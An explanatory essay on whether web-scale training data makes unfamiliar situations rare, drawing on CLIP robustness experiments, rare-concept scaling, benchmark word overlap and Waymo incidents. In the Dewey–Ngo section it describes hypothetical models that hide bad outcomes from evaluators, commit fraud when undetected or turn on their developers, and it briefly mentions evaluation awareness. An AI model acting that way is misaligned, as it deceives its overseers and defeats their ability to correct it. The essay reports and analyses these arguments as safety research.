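# Can broad training data prevent unfamiliar situations when AI does tasks beyond human ability?

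## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

Developers build most AI systems today by machine learning. They give a program many examples of a task and adjust it until its answers fit, instead of writing out rules for the task. Such a system can go wrong in situations unlike its examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, described an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in most machine learning, under which developers can count on good performance only if the situations in use match those in training.

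An obvious way to prevent failures in unfamiliar situations is to train AI systems on examples so varied that hardly any situation is unfamiliar. Large language models, which learn from text gathered across the web, have made this look practical, and some people conclude that such failures are little cause for worry. Others reply that this approach must stop working once AI systems do things no person can do, because nobody can supply the examples.

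### Training, deployment and the gap between them

Suppose a phone app sorts photographs of pets into cats and dogs. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry's *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the same example without the phone. The app's developers gather labelled pictures and adjust the program until it gets them right, which is training. Owners then use the app on their own animals, which is deployment. The training distribution is the range of situations the developers train the system on and how often each occurs. Here it might be daylight pictures only, with nine cats in ten indoors and nine dogs in ten outdoors. The deployment distribution is the range of situations the system is used in and how often each occurs. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A picture taken at night is out-of-distribution for this app because the training set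 had none. Situations that occur in training but extremely rarely also count as out-of-distribution. Generalisation means how the system behaves in situations it did not train on, including easy ones such as a new daylight picture of a cat.

Write x for the situation and y for the right response to it. A distribution shift is then a difference between two joint probabilities:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

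Each of these is a product, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often a situation comes up and P(y | x) is how likely a given response is to be the right one there. When owners start taking pictures at night, P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't, since a cat photographed in the dark is still a cat. P(y | x) changes when the same situation comes to require a different response. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion and becomes slang for a positive one, so that a model trained on the old usage misclassifies sentences of a familiar kind.

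The formula also does not handle cases where nobody has fixed a right response. For example, a photograph of a fox has no right answer in an app that offers only "cat" and "dog". The developers can add a "fox" label, but for harder questions there may be no one who knows what label to add.

More data of the same sort helps in only some of these cases. Adding night pictures fixes the pet app, but adding more text from before the slang changed only reinforces the old meaning. And when no one knows the right response, adding more situations to the training data doesn't show what it is.

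### The objection

The case against worrying runs as follows.

1. AI systems fail in use because they meet situations unlike those in their training.
2. The broader the training data, the rarer such situations become, and with data on the scale of the web they are very rare.
3. So broadly trained systems will seldom fail in use, and failures from unfamiliar situations need little worry.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested training a model on several distributions at once, in the hope that a model that performed well on all of them would also perform well on a new one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) called models trained on large and diverse data a "particularly promising approach to robustness", but warned that they might not handle spurious correlations or changes over time.

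Zhai states the claim plainly in *Contextures* (2025), a doctoral thesis on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The pretraining set is so large, Zhai writes, that developers are "very unlikely to have test samples that do not appear" in it. Zhai uses this claim only to justify limiting one chapter to shifts in which every deployment situation lies within the range of the training data and only the frequencies differ. Zhai adds that developers usually train a model further on a new domain before using it there, and assumes throughout that the right response to a given input stays fixed. The chapter's main lesson is that good performance under distribution shift is extremely hard to achieve, even with the problem narrowed this way. Zhai therefore states the objection's middle step but does not draw its conclusion.

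A little arithmetic shows what the objection needs. Call coverage, C, the share of deployment situations that have close counterparts in the training data. Let a be the failure rate in covered situations and b the failure rate in the rest. Then

overall failure rate = C · a + (1 − C) · b

The objection is that broad training data brings coverage, C, close to 1. It depends on the unstated assumption that a, the failure rate in familiar situations, is close to zero. If, for illustration, coverage is 99.9% and the system fails in 1% of familiar situations and 50% of unfamiliar ones, it fails about 1.05% of the time overall. Nearly all of those failures happen in familiar situations, because high coverage makes unfamiliar situations rare without lowering the failure rate in familiar ones.

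There is fairly good evidence for the objection's claim that broader training data helps to some degree. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a small, clean test with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models had to work out a simple linear rule from examples. One trained on numbers between −1 and 1, another on numbers between −5 and 5, and both were then tested on larger and larger numbers. At the largest test scale, 10, the narrowly trained model had a mean squared error of 27.06 and the broader one 1.61. At scale 1, however, the narrow model was far more accurate. A model trained on numbers between −100 and 100 made large errors even inside its training range, but the paper is cautious about the cause because the wider range also made the targets much larger and more variable. It interprets the results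 as showing that broader training can delay the decline in accuracy but does not by itself remove the problem.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues are more specific about which failures breadth reaches. They distinguish shifts that bring in something new, like the night pictures, from shifts that only reshuffle what was already there. Suppose the pet app's users mostly photograph cats outdoors and dogs indoors. Every such combination occurred in training, yet an app that learned to rely on carpet and grass will now get many animals wrong. For logistic regression, a simple method of classification, the paper proves why pretraining cannot help here. The weights a model ends up with have the form

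final weights = w* + (the part of the starting weights that lies outside the directions in which the training data vary)

where w* depends only on the final, task-specific dataset. Pretraining sets the starting weights. It can therefore change how the model behaves in directions the task data never explored, and has no effect where those data already determine the answer. Experiments with image classifiers came out the same way. Pretrained models coped much better than others when the test pictures had an unfamiliar tint or hung upside down. They gained almost nothing when a tint had gone along with the label in training and then ceased to. In a hair-colour task, 64 carefully balanced examples gave a more robust model than the whole of a large set of celebrity photographs.

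This counts against the objection's first premise. Some failures under distribution shift involve nothing unfamiliar. Better-balanced data fixes those failures, and a very small amount may be enough.

### The reply

According to the reply, broad training data does work where people can supply it, so the argument depends on where the data come from. Human-made data are records of what people did, wrote or judged. A task beyond human ability is one that no person can perform, though people may still be able to check the result. For example, a mathematician may be able to verify a proof that no mathematician could have found.

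1. Human-made data hold only what people have done, written or judged.
2. A system that performs a task beyond human ability must meet situations, or produce responses, that lie outside what people have done, written or judged.
3. So no human-made dataset contains close counterparts of them, however large it grows.
4. So breadth cannot make unfamiliar situations rare in such tasks, and failures caused by them remain a reason for worry.

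In the forum post *alignment as an evaluation problem*, a self-described layperson interprets the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, as holding a similar view. On this interpretation, we would probably be safe if the data developers use to test and correct a model covered every possible use, including superintelligent actions. The reply is that people could never assemble such data.

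Each larger dataset strengthens the objection a little but does not affect the reply, which concerns the kind of data, not the amount. For the same reason, even encouraging evidence from tasks people can already do cannot refute the reply.

### Where the two arguments part

The reply assumes that training data must be human-made, but a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself produces its own examples, and the rules decide who won. Self-generated data like this come from a system's own actions, scored by rules or an automatic checker, so they are not limited to what people have achieved. But somebody must be able to write the rules or the checker. This is easy for a game, but nobody knows how to do it for a judgement such as whether a policy will leave a country better off in thirty years.

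The reply is also unclear about what is supposed to be new. A famous unsolved problem in mathematics can be an ordinary input that thousands of people have typed out, even though no one has written the answer. Zhai's sentence about test samples concerns inputs, so it does not cover this case. In other cases, such as the fox, the input and output may both be of familiar kinds, but the standard for judging them is missing. These distinctions also blur over time, because a system that acts in the world creates its own next inputs. For example, a Go move that no person would play leads to positions no person has faced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the data interactive language models encounter depend on the models' own behaviour, and that keeping them reliable is more like monitoring a changing system than certifying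 a fixed one.

The objection also depends on rare failures being unimportant, but harm depends on how much damage each failure does as well as how often failures happen. An event that a single driver may never encounter will still happen regularly across a large fleet of driverless cars. The problem is worse for a high-stakes decision, meaning a single decision whose failure does large or irreversible harm before anyone can retrain the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Joe Carlsmith, who both write on the risks of advanced AI, have argued that the most dangerous situations are ones that developers cannot safely rehearse. If they are right, the rare situations and the most harmful ones overlap, and an average over all deployment situations hides the most harmful failures.

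AI systems often succeed in unfamiliar situations, though both sides tend to assume they will fail. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, selected pictures as out-of-distribution and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o still answered 65.13% of one such set correctly. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that people and other animals handle conditions quite unlike their past experience. The reply therefore depends on a further premise, seldom stated, that systems do badly enough on tasks beyond human ability for the novelty to be dangerous. That is an empirical claim, and it may well be true of some tasks and false of others.

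The assumption also fails in the other direction. *OODBench* reports that some of the models' false descriptions were of pictures that were not out-of-distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a failure that does not depend on a structural mismatch between training and deployment. The same training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on the developers' tests but behave differently in use, because the data did not determine which of several rules to learn. The paper found this in systems for medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and language processing, among others. In the formula above, these failures count toward a, which the objection sets to zero.

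### Whether "out-of-distribution" means anything for a language model

Everything so far has relied on being able to tell whether a situation was in the training data. Someone can check this for the pet app, but many researchers doubt that the question has a clear answer for a language model trained on much of the web.

Almost any long prompt is new as an exact string of words. For example, a request for a limerick about customs duties on umbrellas, addressed to a retired lighthouse keeper, has probably never appeared anywhere, but a current chatbot can write one by recombining what it learned from text about limericks, tariffs and lighthouses. If the training distribution includes every possible recombination of existing text, it is hard to name a written request that falls outside it. Counting only exact matches would put nearly every request outside, even though most of them cause no problems.

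Technical papers report the same difficulty. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution blurred once developers trained on web-scale text. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that it is often hard to say what a training "distribution" includes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that calling a task "new" can obscure what a system has demonstrated, since a task may be new to the user but closely resemble something in the pretraining data.

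One way around the problem is to build a model small enough for its training data to be known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers trained a model on the stories from scratch, letter by letter, and then put a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Typos were new to that model, so the researchers could set how much novelty each story contained. Nobody has that kind of control over a commercial model. The paper also treats jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, as out-of-distribution input, which is reasonable but uses the term more loosely.

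*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that for language models, distribution shift can involve changes in the inputs, the form of the interaction, the goals people set and, in an evaluation, the scoring rule. A model tuned on short questions may therefore face an unfamiliar situation when someone asks it to run an office for a week, even if every email it reads is ordinary. Tests can also differ from use in ways a model detects, and a model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

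The term is still useful. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that the performance of language models can drop abruptly under severe shifts, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon, and anyone can specify those differences beforehand. But if people apply the label only after a failure, any failure can then be explained as falling outside the data. A useful claim about coverage has to say how a situation is new before anyone knows how the system performed.

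The doubt also weakens the objection. If every recombination of human text counts as familiar, training data covers nearly every situation, but only by definition. Language models still make mistakes, and under this definition they make almost all of them in familiar situations, so the claim that failures come from unfamiliar ones must be rejected.

### Dewey, Ngo and the two kinds of failure

A short exchange between two AI safety writers shows the opposite problem, in which "distribution shift" is used so broadly that it covers everything. In the forum post *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Daniel Dewey sorts the ways training could produce systematically harmful models into two categories.

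Dewey's "evaluation breakdown" happens during training. As a model's behaviour becomes more sophisticated, the human or automatic evaluator can no longer fully follow it, and the model can score well by hiding bad outcomes or controlling what the evaluator learns. Dewey compares this to a company that uses its resources and specialist knowledge to keep regulators uninformed. "High-level distribution shift" can happen even if the evaluator misses nothing. The basic workings of the domain stay the same, so the model remains competent, but some larger feature of its circumstances changes and its behaviour changes with it. A model might commit fraud once it can get away with it, or keep maximising sales after the product turns out to be harmful. In a closely related failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

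Richard Ngo objected to the second heading. He imagined a model that grows more intelligent during training, while its environment stays the same, until it realises that it could turn on its developers. He also pointed to humans, who developed dangerous skills and goals in their ancestral environment, which then led them to change their surroundings. He added that the concept of distribution shift does not narrow anything down, because everything in the real world shifts all the time. CS 182's *Distribution shift* (2022), a set of slides for a deep-learning course, supports that last point by describing the real world as full of distribution shift, often benign and sometimes harmful.

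Dewey thought both examples fitted his account. In the first, either the developers cannot recognise the newly available behaviour as harmful, or they never put the more capable model into the situations where the behaviour appears. A weaker version's good behaviour in those situations is no reason to expect the same from the more capable one. In the second, evolution, the environment clearly changed, regardless of who changed it. He accepted that unusual training methods might produce other kinds of failure.

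Ngo replied that this definition makes any catastrophic misbehaviour a distribution shift, because the system caused no catastrophes in training. He did not deny that shifts occur on the way to a catastrophe, but he thought they were an uninteresting way to describe it. In what he called an unfair analogy, he compared this to blaming the danger people pose on the fact that some now live in different places from their ancestors, when in his view the danger comes from how people think.

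He seems right about the definition, and his growing model exposes a gap in the idea of coverage, which compares situations with data but leaves out the system. A situation can have thousands of close counterparts in training and still offer a more capable model an action that no earlier version could have carried out. Dewey's scheme is still useful in practice because its two headings call for different work: better judging of what a model does, and training on situations that developers have so far missed.

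The objection gains little under either heading. If evaluators misjudge what a model does in training, a broader set of examples marked by the same evaluators repeats the mistake more widely. If every catastrophe counts as a distribution shift, then failures come from unfamiliar situations by definition, but the premise that broad data makes such situations rare no longer holds. For example, a model may have read a million accounts of fraud in training without ever having been in a position to commit fraud undetected.

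## Image recognition trained on the web

Image recognition supplied the strongest early evidence for the objection. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned to recognise objects from pictures and captions on the web, and it handled unusual pictures far better than earlier classifiers had. People can do this task easily, they wrote most of the text CLIP learned from, and they can usually tell at a glance whether it has named an object correctly. Mistakes in these tests do no harm. The dispute is over whether CLIP did well on unusual pictures because it generalised or because it had trained on many like them.

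### CLIP and the altered ImageNet tests

Before CLIP, researchers usually trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. These classifiers did well on new photographs from the same collection but much worse on variants of the ImageNet test that other researchers built later. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that one standard network, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on seven such variants as on the ordinary test.

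OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. To cover as many subjects as possible, OpenAI searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. A training batch of N pictures and N texts has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training uses a score called a contrastive loss to adjust both networks so that the two lists are similar for the real pairs and dissimilar for the other N² − N.

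To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP chooses the phrase whose list of numbers is closest to the picture's. OpenAI could therefore test CLIP on ImageNet without training it on any of ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier network that had trained on all of those photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list these scores for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models:

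| Test | Pictures | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary test photographs | 63.38% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered in much the same way | 55.96% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 of the categories | 69.24% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.32% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds | 44.14% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 31.44% |

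A classifier trained on ImageNet alone does much worse on the sketches, typically getting only about 14% of them right if it gets 68% of the ordinary photographs right. On ImageNetV2, where the change is slight, most ImageNet classifiers lose 12 percentage points and OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Averaged over the five variants, the CLIP model in the table keeps about 77% of its score on the ordinary photographs. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on ImageNet typically keep less than half. This comparison is rough because ImageNet-R has fewer categories to choose from, which makes it easier.

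OpenAI also tried adding narrow data to the broad data, using ImageNet's training photographs to fit a final classifier on top of what CLIP had already learned. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the variants fell slightly. The added data came from the same distribution as the ordinary test, and the only variant on which it improved accuracy was ImageNetV2, which closely resembles that test.

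### Tracing the gain to the training data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its scores alone do not show that breadth was responsible. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases people use to query the model, and the contrastive loss. Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers used a measure that allows for this:

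effective robustness = accuracy on the altered test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

Here β gives the predicted accuracy on the altered test for an ImageNet classifier with the same score on the ordinary test. A model has positive effective robustness only if it beats that prediction.

To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with category labels. The captions made no difference to effective robustness. The researchers then trained a network without full captions on about 15 million varied Flickr pictures. It learned first from the pictures alone, and then from labels that a simple search for category names had found in about 11% of the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet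 and averaged 18.8% on the altered tests. CLIP trained on the same collection with all its captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

The other possible explanations also failed. Models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness. More than a hundred experiments with different query phrases produced no real gain. Earlier work had already found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out size alone. The remaining explanation was the kind of images used for training. Captions had helped indirectly, by letting developers use varied pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

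Some of these experiments used weak models. The one trained on full ImageNet captions, for example, got only 31.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. Still, *Interpreting CLIP* also found that CLIP models were robust when trained on web collections but not when trained on captioned ImageNet pictures.

The result supports the objection, but it has two possible explanations. Training on varied pictures may have given CLIP features that also work on kinds of pictures it has never seen, which would lower b, the failure rate in uncovered situations. Or the web may already contain plenty of sketches and paintings, in which case the training data raised coverage, C, and b may not have changed. The difference matters for tasks beyond human ability because raising coverage requires examples that someone can supply.

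### Removing the closest pictures

Outsiders could not settle this with OpenAI's own data. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI did not release the data, so readers had to trust the company's analysis of how much the data overlapped with the tests. Researchers instead used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images on which others had trained their own versions of CLIP.

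Mayilvahanan and colleagues first measured how closely these images resembled the test pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produces for each. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with nothing similar in the training data to as much as 69% on those with a near-copy.

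They then removed the advantage and retrained:

1. For each test picture, find the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and record how close it is.
2. Delete every web picture that is closer to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP from scratch on what is left, and test it.

The researchers started with about 201 million images, made up of ImageNet and a version of LAION with most duplicates removed. For each test, they deleted the web images that were closer to the test pictures than anything in ImageNet was. Deleting 8.3 million images that were too close to the sketches reduced accuracy on them from 50.21% to 44.78%. For ImageNet-R, deleting 5.7 million images reduced accuracy from 72.90% to 69.48%. On the other tests, far fewer images were too close, and accuracy barely changed.

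An ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would have scored about 14% on the sketches, so roughly 30 points of CLIP's advantage remained after the researchers removed the closest images. They concluded that close matches were one factor but not the main one. This looked like good evidence that broad data had lowered b.

However, the paper acknowledged a gap in the method. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, chairs and much else, so CLIP had still trained on millions of drawings.

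### Training on photographs only

A year later, several of the same researchers closed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases. Renditions are mostly sketches, paintings and graphics, with flat or simplified textures. The researchers used these labels to build a program that sorted the rest of the collection, and set it so that about 98% of the images it accepted would be classified correctly. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions, around 11 million, were renditions.

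The team trained a new CLIP on 57 million natural photographs and tested it on renditions, after removing misfiled pictures from the tests. For comparison, it trained other CLIP models on equally large sets that included renditions:

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |
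| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The second row alone would not prove that the missing renditions caused the drop, because random web images also include collages and other ambiguous cases, but the third row comes close to proving it. The ratio of the photograph-only model's accuracy to its counterpart's hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. This suggests more photographs would not close the gap, though the experiment did not test billions of them.

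This directly challenges the 2023 conclusion, and the later experiment tests it better. The paper's claim that web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalisation seems too strong, though. Guessing among hundreds of categories would score about 1% or less, so a model that had trained on no clear renditions and got 17.81% of them right had generalised to some extent. The researchers also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helped the model recognise drawings, although training on drawings was much more efficient.

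Broad training data therefore helped CLIP greatly, and much of that help came from covering kinds of images that would otherwise have been unfamiliar. That is good enough for image recognition because people have already put many of these images, such as drawings of dogs, online.

### The price of rare concepts

Even on the web, some things are scarce. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, appeared in five collections of captioned images. An appearance counted only if the caption named the concept and a separate program detected it in the picture. The researchers then compared these counts with how well 34 models recognised, retrieved or drew the same concepts. For recognition, the relation was roughly

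accuracy ≈ α + β · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training images that show the concept, and α and β are constants for a given model and task (this β has nothing to do with the one above). Each tenfold increase in n adds the same number of percentage points.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 10 points and that a model recognises a rare snake 30% of the time after training on 100 pictures of it. Gaining the 30 points needed to reach 60% would take three tenfold increases, to 100,000 pictures. If the first 100 pictures came from a web collection of 400 million images, a developer who gathered more of the web in the same proportions would need 400 billion images to find enough snakes. The developer could instead collect the missing 99,900 pictures directly, but only if they knew beforehand that the snake mattered.

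More than two-thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates, and the collections were mostly short of the same ones, even though their makers had gathered and filtered the data differently. Another sample of the web therefore tends to add more of what is already plentiful. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and found that 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

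Rare things may often be hard to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks a lot like several other birds, and extra pictures may not fully solve this problem. But the relation held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images closest to the tests, and again with 30 million artificial image-caption pairs in which the concepts had quite different frequencies. The second result makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole pattern.

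The relation also complicates the definition of coverage, which treats a situation as either having close counterparts in training or not. In these data, coverage is a matter of degree. A concept with ten training pictures is covered slightly better than one with five, and accuracy improves slowly across the whole range of picture counts.

### Distortions that the web lacks

For years, researchers tested classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. Such pictures are common on the web, so ImageNet-C no longer measures how a web-trained model handles unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions to replace it. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, one pastes unrelated image patches over it, and one redraws it in bent vertical lines. The others add geometric shapes, digital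 glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

These distortions are probably rare online, but it is hard to be sure. The researchers used a standard measure of distance between image collections and found that LAION-C was about 70 from the web data, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also treated the models' lower scores as evidence of novelty, but this evidence is weaker because familiar images can be difficult too.

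One large web-trained model identified 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly when choosing among 16 broad categories. Its accuracy fell to 24.6% with pasted patches and 45.2% with mosaics, but only to 88.2% with the checkerboard. Further training on about 336,000 distorted pictures raised accuracy to 67.4% with patches and 80.6% with mosaics. This large improvement shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be recognisable.

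Yet models did surprisingly well without that experience. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with two and a half seconds to view each picture. The best model far outscored the best person on three of the distortions and was about level on the other three, although people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. The comparison somewhat favors the models because it uses the best of several dozen, but it is still fairly good evidence that broad training lowers b as well as raising C. Models and people also tended to fail on different pictures, so the models probably relied on different cues, possibly including the background.

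The researchers made the test by degrading clear photographs whose contents they already knew, so they could grade answers even for images that no participant identified correctly. This method works whenever someone can start from an easy case and make it harder, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer in any form.

### Word overlap in language models

The same doubt about familiar tests has reached language models. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, trained small language models on four text collections and tested them on ten standard sets of questions. For each pair of collection and test, they calculated

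H = − Σ P_test(w) · log P_train(w)

where P_test(w) and P_train(w) are the shares of the test and of the training text that consist of the word w, and the sum runs over all words. H, the cross-entropy, is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the training text.

Models scored higher when H was lower. On a set of easy school science questions, a mid-sized model scored 65.87% after training on educational web pages (H = 11.19) and 54.55% after training on a general web collection (H = 11.65). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the general collection had the lower H and gave the better score, even though developers usually regard the educational text as higher in quality. About 99.9% of the words in the tests appeared in every collection, so the differences in scores came from how often the words appeared. Training on larger samples of the same collection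 also raised scores while H stayed the same, which resembles the frequency effect in images.

This is weaker evidence than the image experiments. Chung and Kim compared only a few collections and did not remove the overlapping text and retrain. Educational pages share vocabulary with science questions, but they also explain science, and counting single words cannot separate the two effects. The largest model had 3.36 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the mid-sized models scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing would give, so differences between their scores mean very little.

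Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, go further and argue that no fixed training set can cover open-ended use. Their clearest example is a question about something that happened after training ended, which a model can answer only by looking it up. They recommend systems that recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and then search, use a tool, or hand the question to a person. The paper proposes this approach but does not test it experimentally. Recognising unfamiliar situations is also difficult, since models often give wrong answers fluently and without any sign of doubt.

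CLIP's 2021 scores are out of date. So are the LAION-C results for the two commercial models tested, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones. It has also become harder to test how much such models generalise. The photograph-only experiment required a public dataset, a program to sort it, and several new models trained from scratch. Many developers no longer disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on their current models.

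## Driverless cars and rare events on the road

Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to a federal regulator, so the public can see how some of these systems perform. Driving is a task people can do and judge. Developers can record ordinary traffic, simulate variations of it and check a car's behaviour against the law, so they have about as good a chance as any AI developer of covering their task with data.

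Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo says its software has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, counting both real roads and simulation.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

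| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

That is 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82% fewer with any injury, regardless of who was at fault. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities that get little snow. Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries to account for crashes nobody reported to the police. This seems reasonable, but it makes the injury comparison somewhat dependent on an estimate.

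These are the company's own figures, but other work supports them. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers covered the first 56.7 million miles and, as Waymo reports, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though from a small sample.

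This is strong evidence for the objection. Broad experience and a lot of engineering have brought the overall rate of harmful crashes well below the human rate. But crash statistics leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, and regulators have found a fair amount of it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. The company reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

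However, the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars blocked fire engines and buses, and a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some blocked one another.

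Hundreds of cars needing help at the same time was new, though a dark junction was nothing very unusual for any one car. A dataset that records one car's surroundings at a time could contain every kind of junction without showing hundreds of cars needing help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure".

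Waymo suspended its service during the outage and told its cars to pull over. It then began sending information about regional outages to the whole fleet, so that cars would hesitate less at dark junctions, and said it would revise its emergency procedures. Training the cars on more pictures of dark traffic lights would probably have helped little.

### Stopped school buses

The second failure involved stopped school buses, which are common. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on too early. *Investigation* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes one case in which a car went around the front of a bus near children who were getting off.

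Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A 20 August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. It then sometimes classified a car stopped for a bus as an obstruction and moved it out of the way. Waymo corrected this between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

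The software had changed, but school buses and the law had not. This failure therefore counts toward a, the failure rate in familiar situations, and it supports Ngo's complaint that comparing situations with data leaves out the system. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced in August.

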